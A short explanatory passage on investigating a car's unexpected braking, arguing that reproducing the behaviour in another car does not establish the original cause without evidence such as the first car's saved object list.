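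A successful reproduction can mislead her too. If another car brakes for the shadow when she drives it past the sign, the original car may still have braked for something else. To connect the two events, she needs evidence from the first, such as the original car's saved object list.
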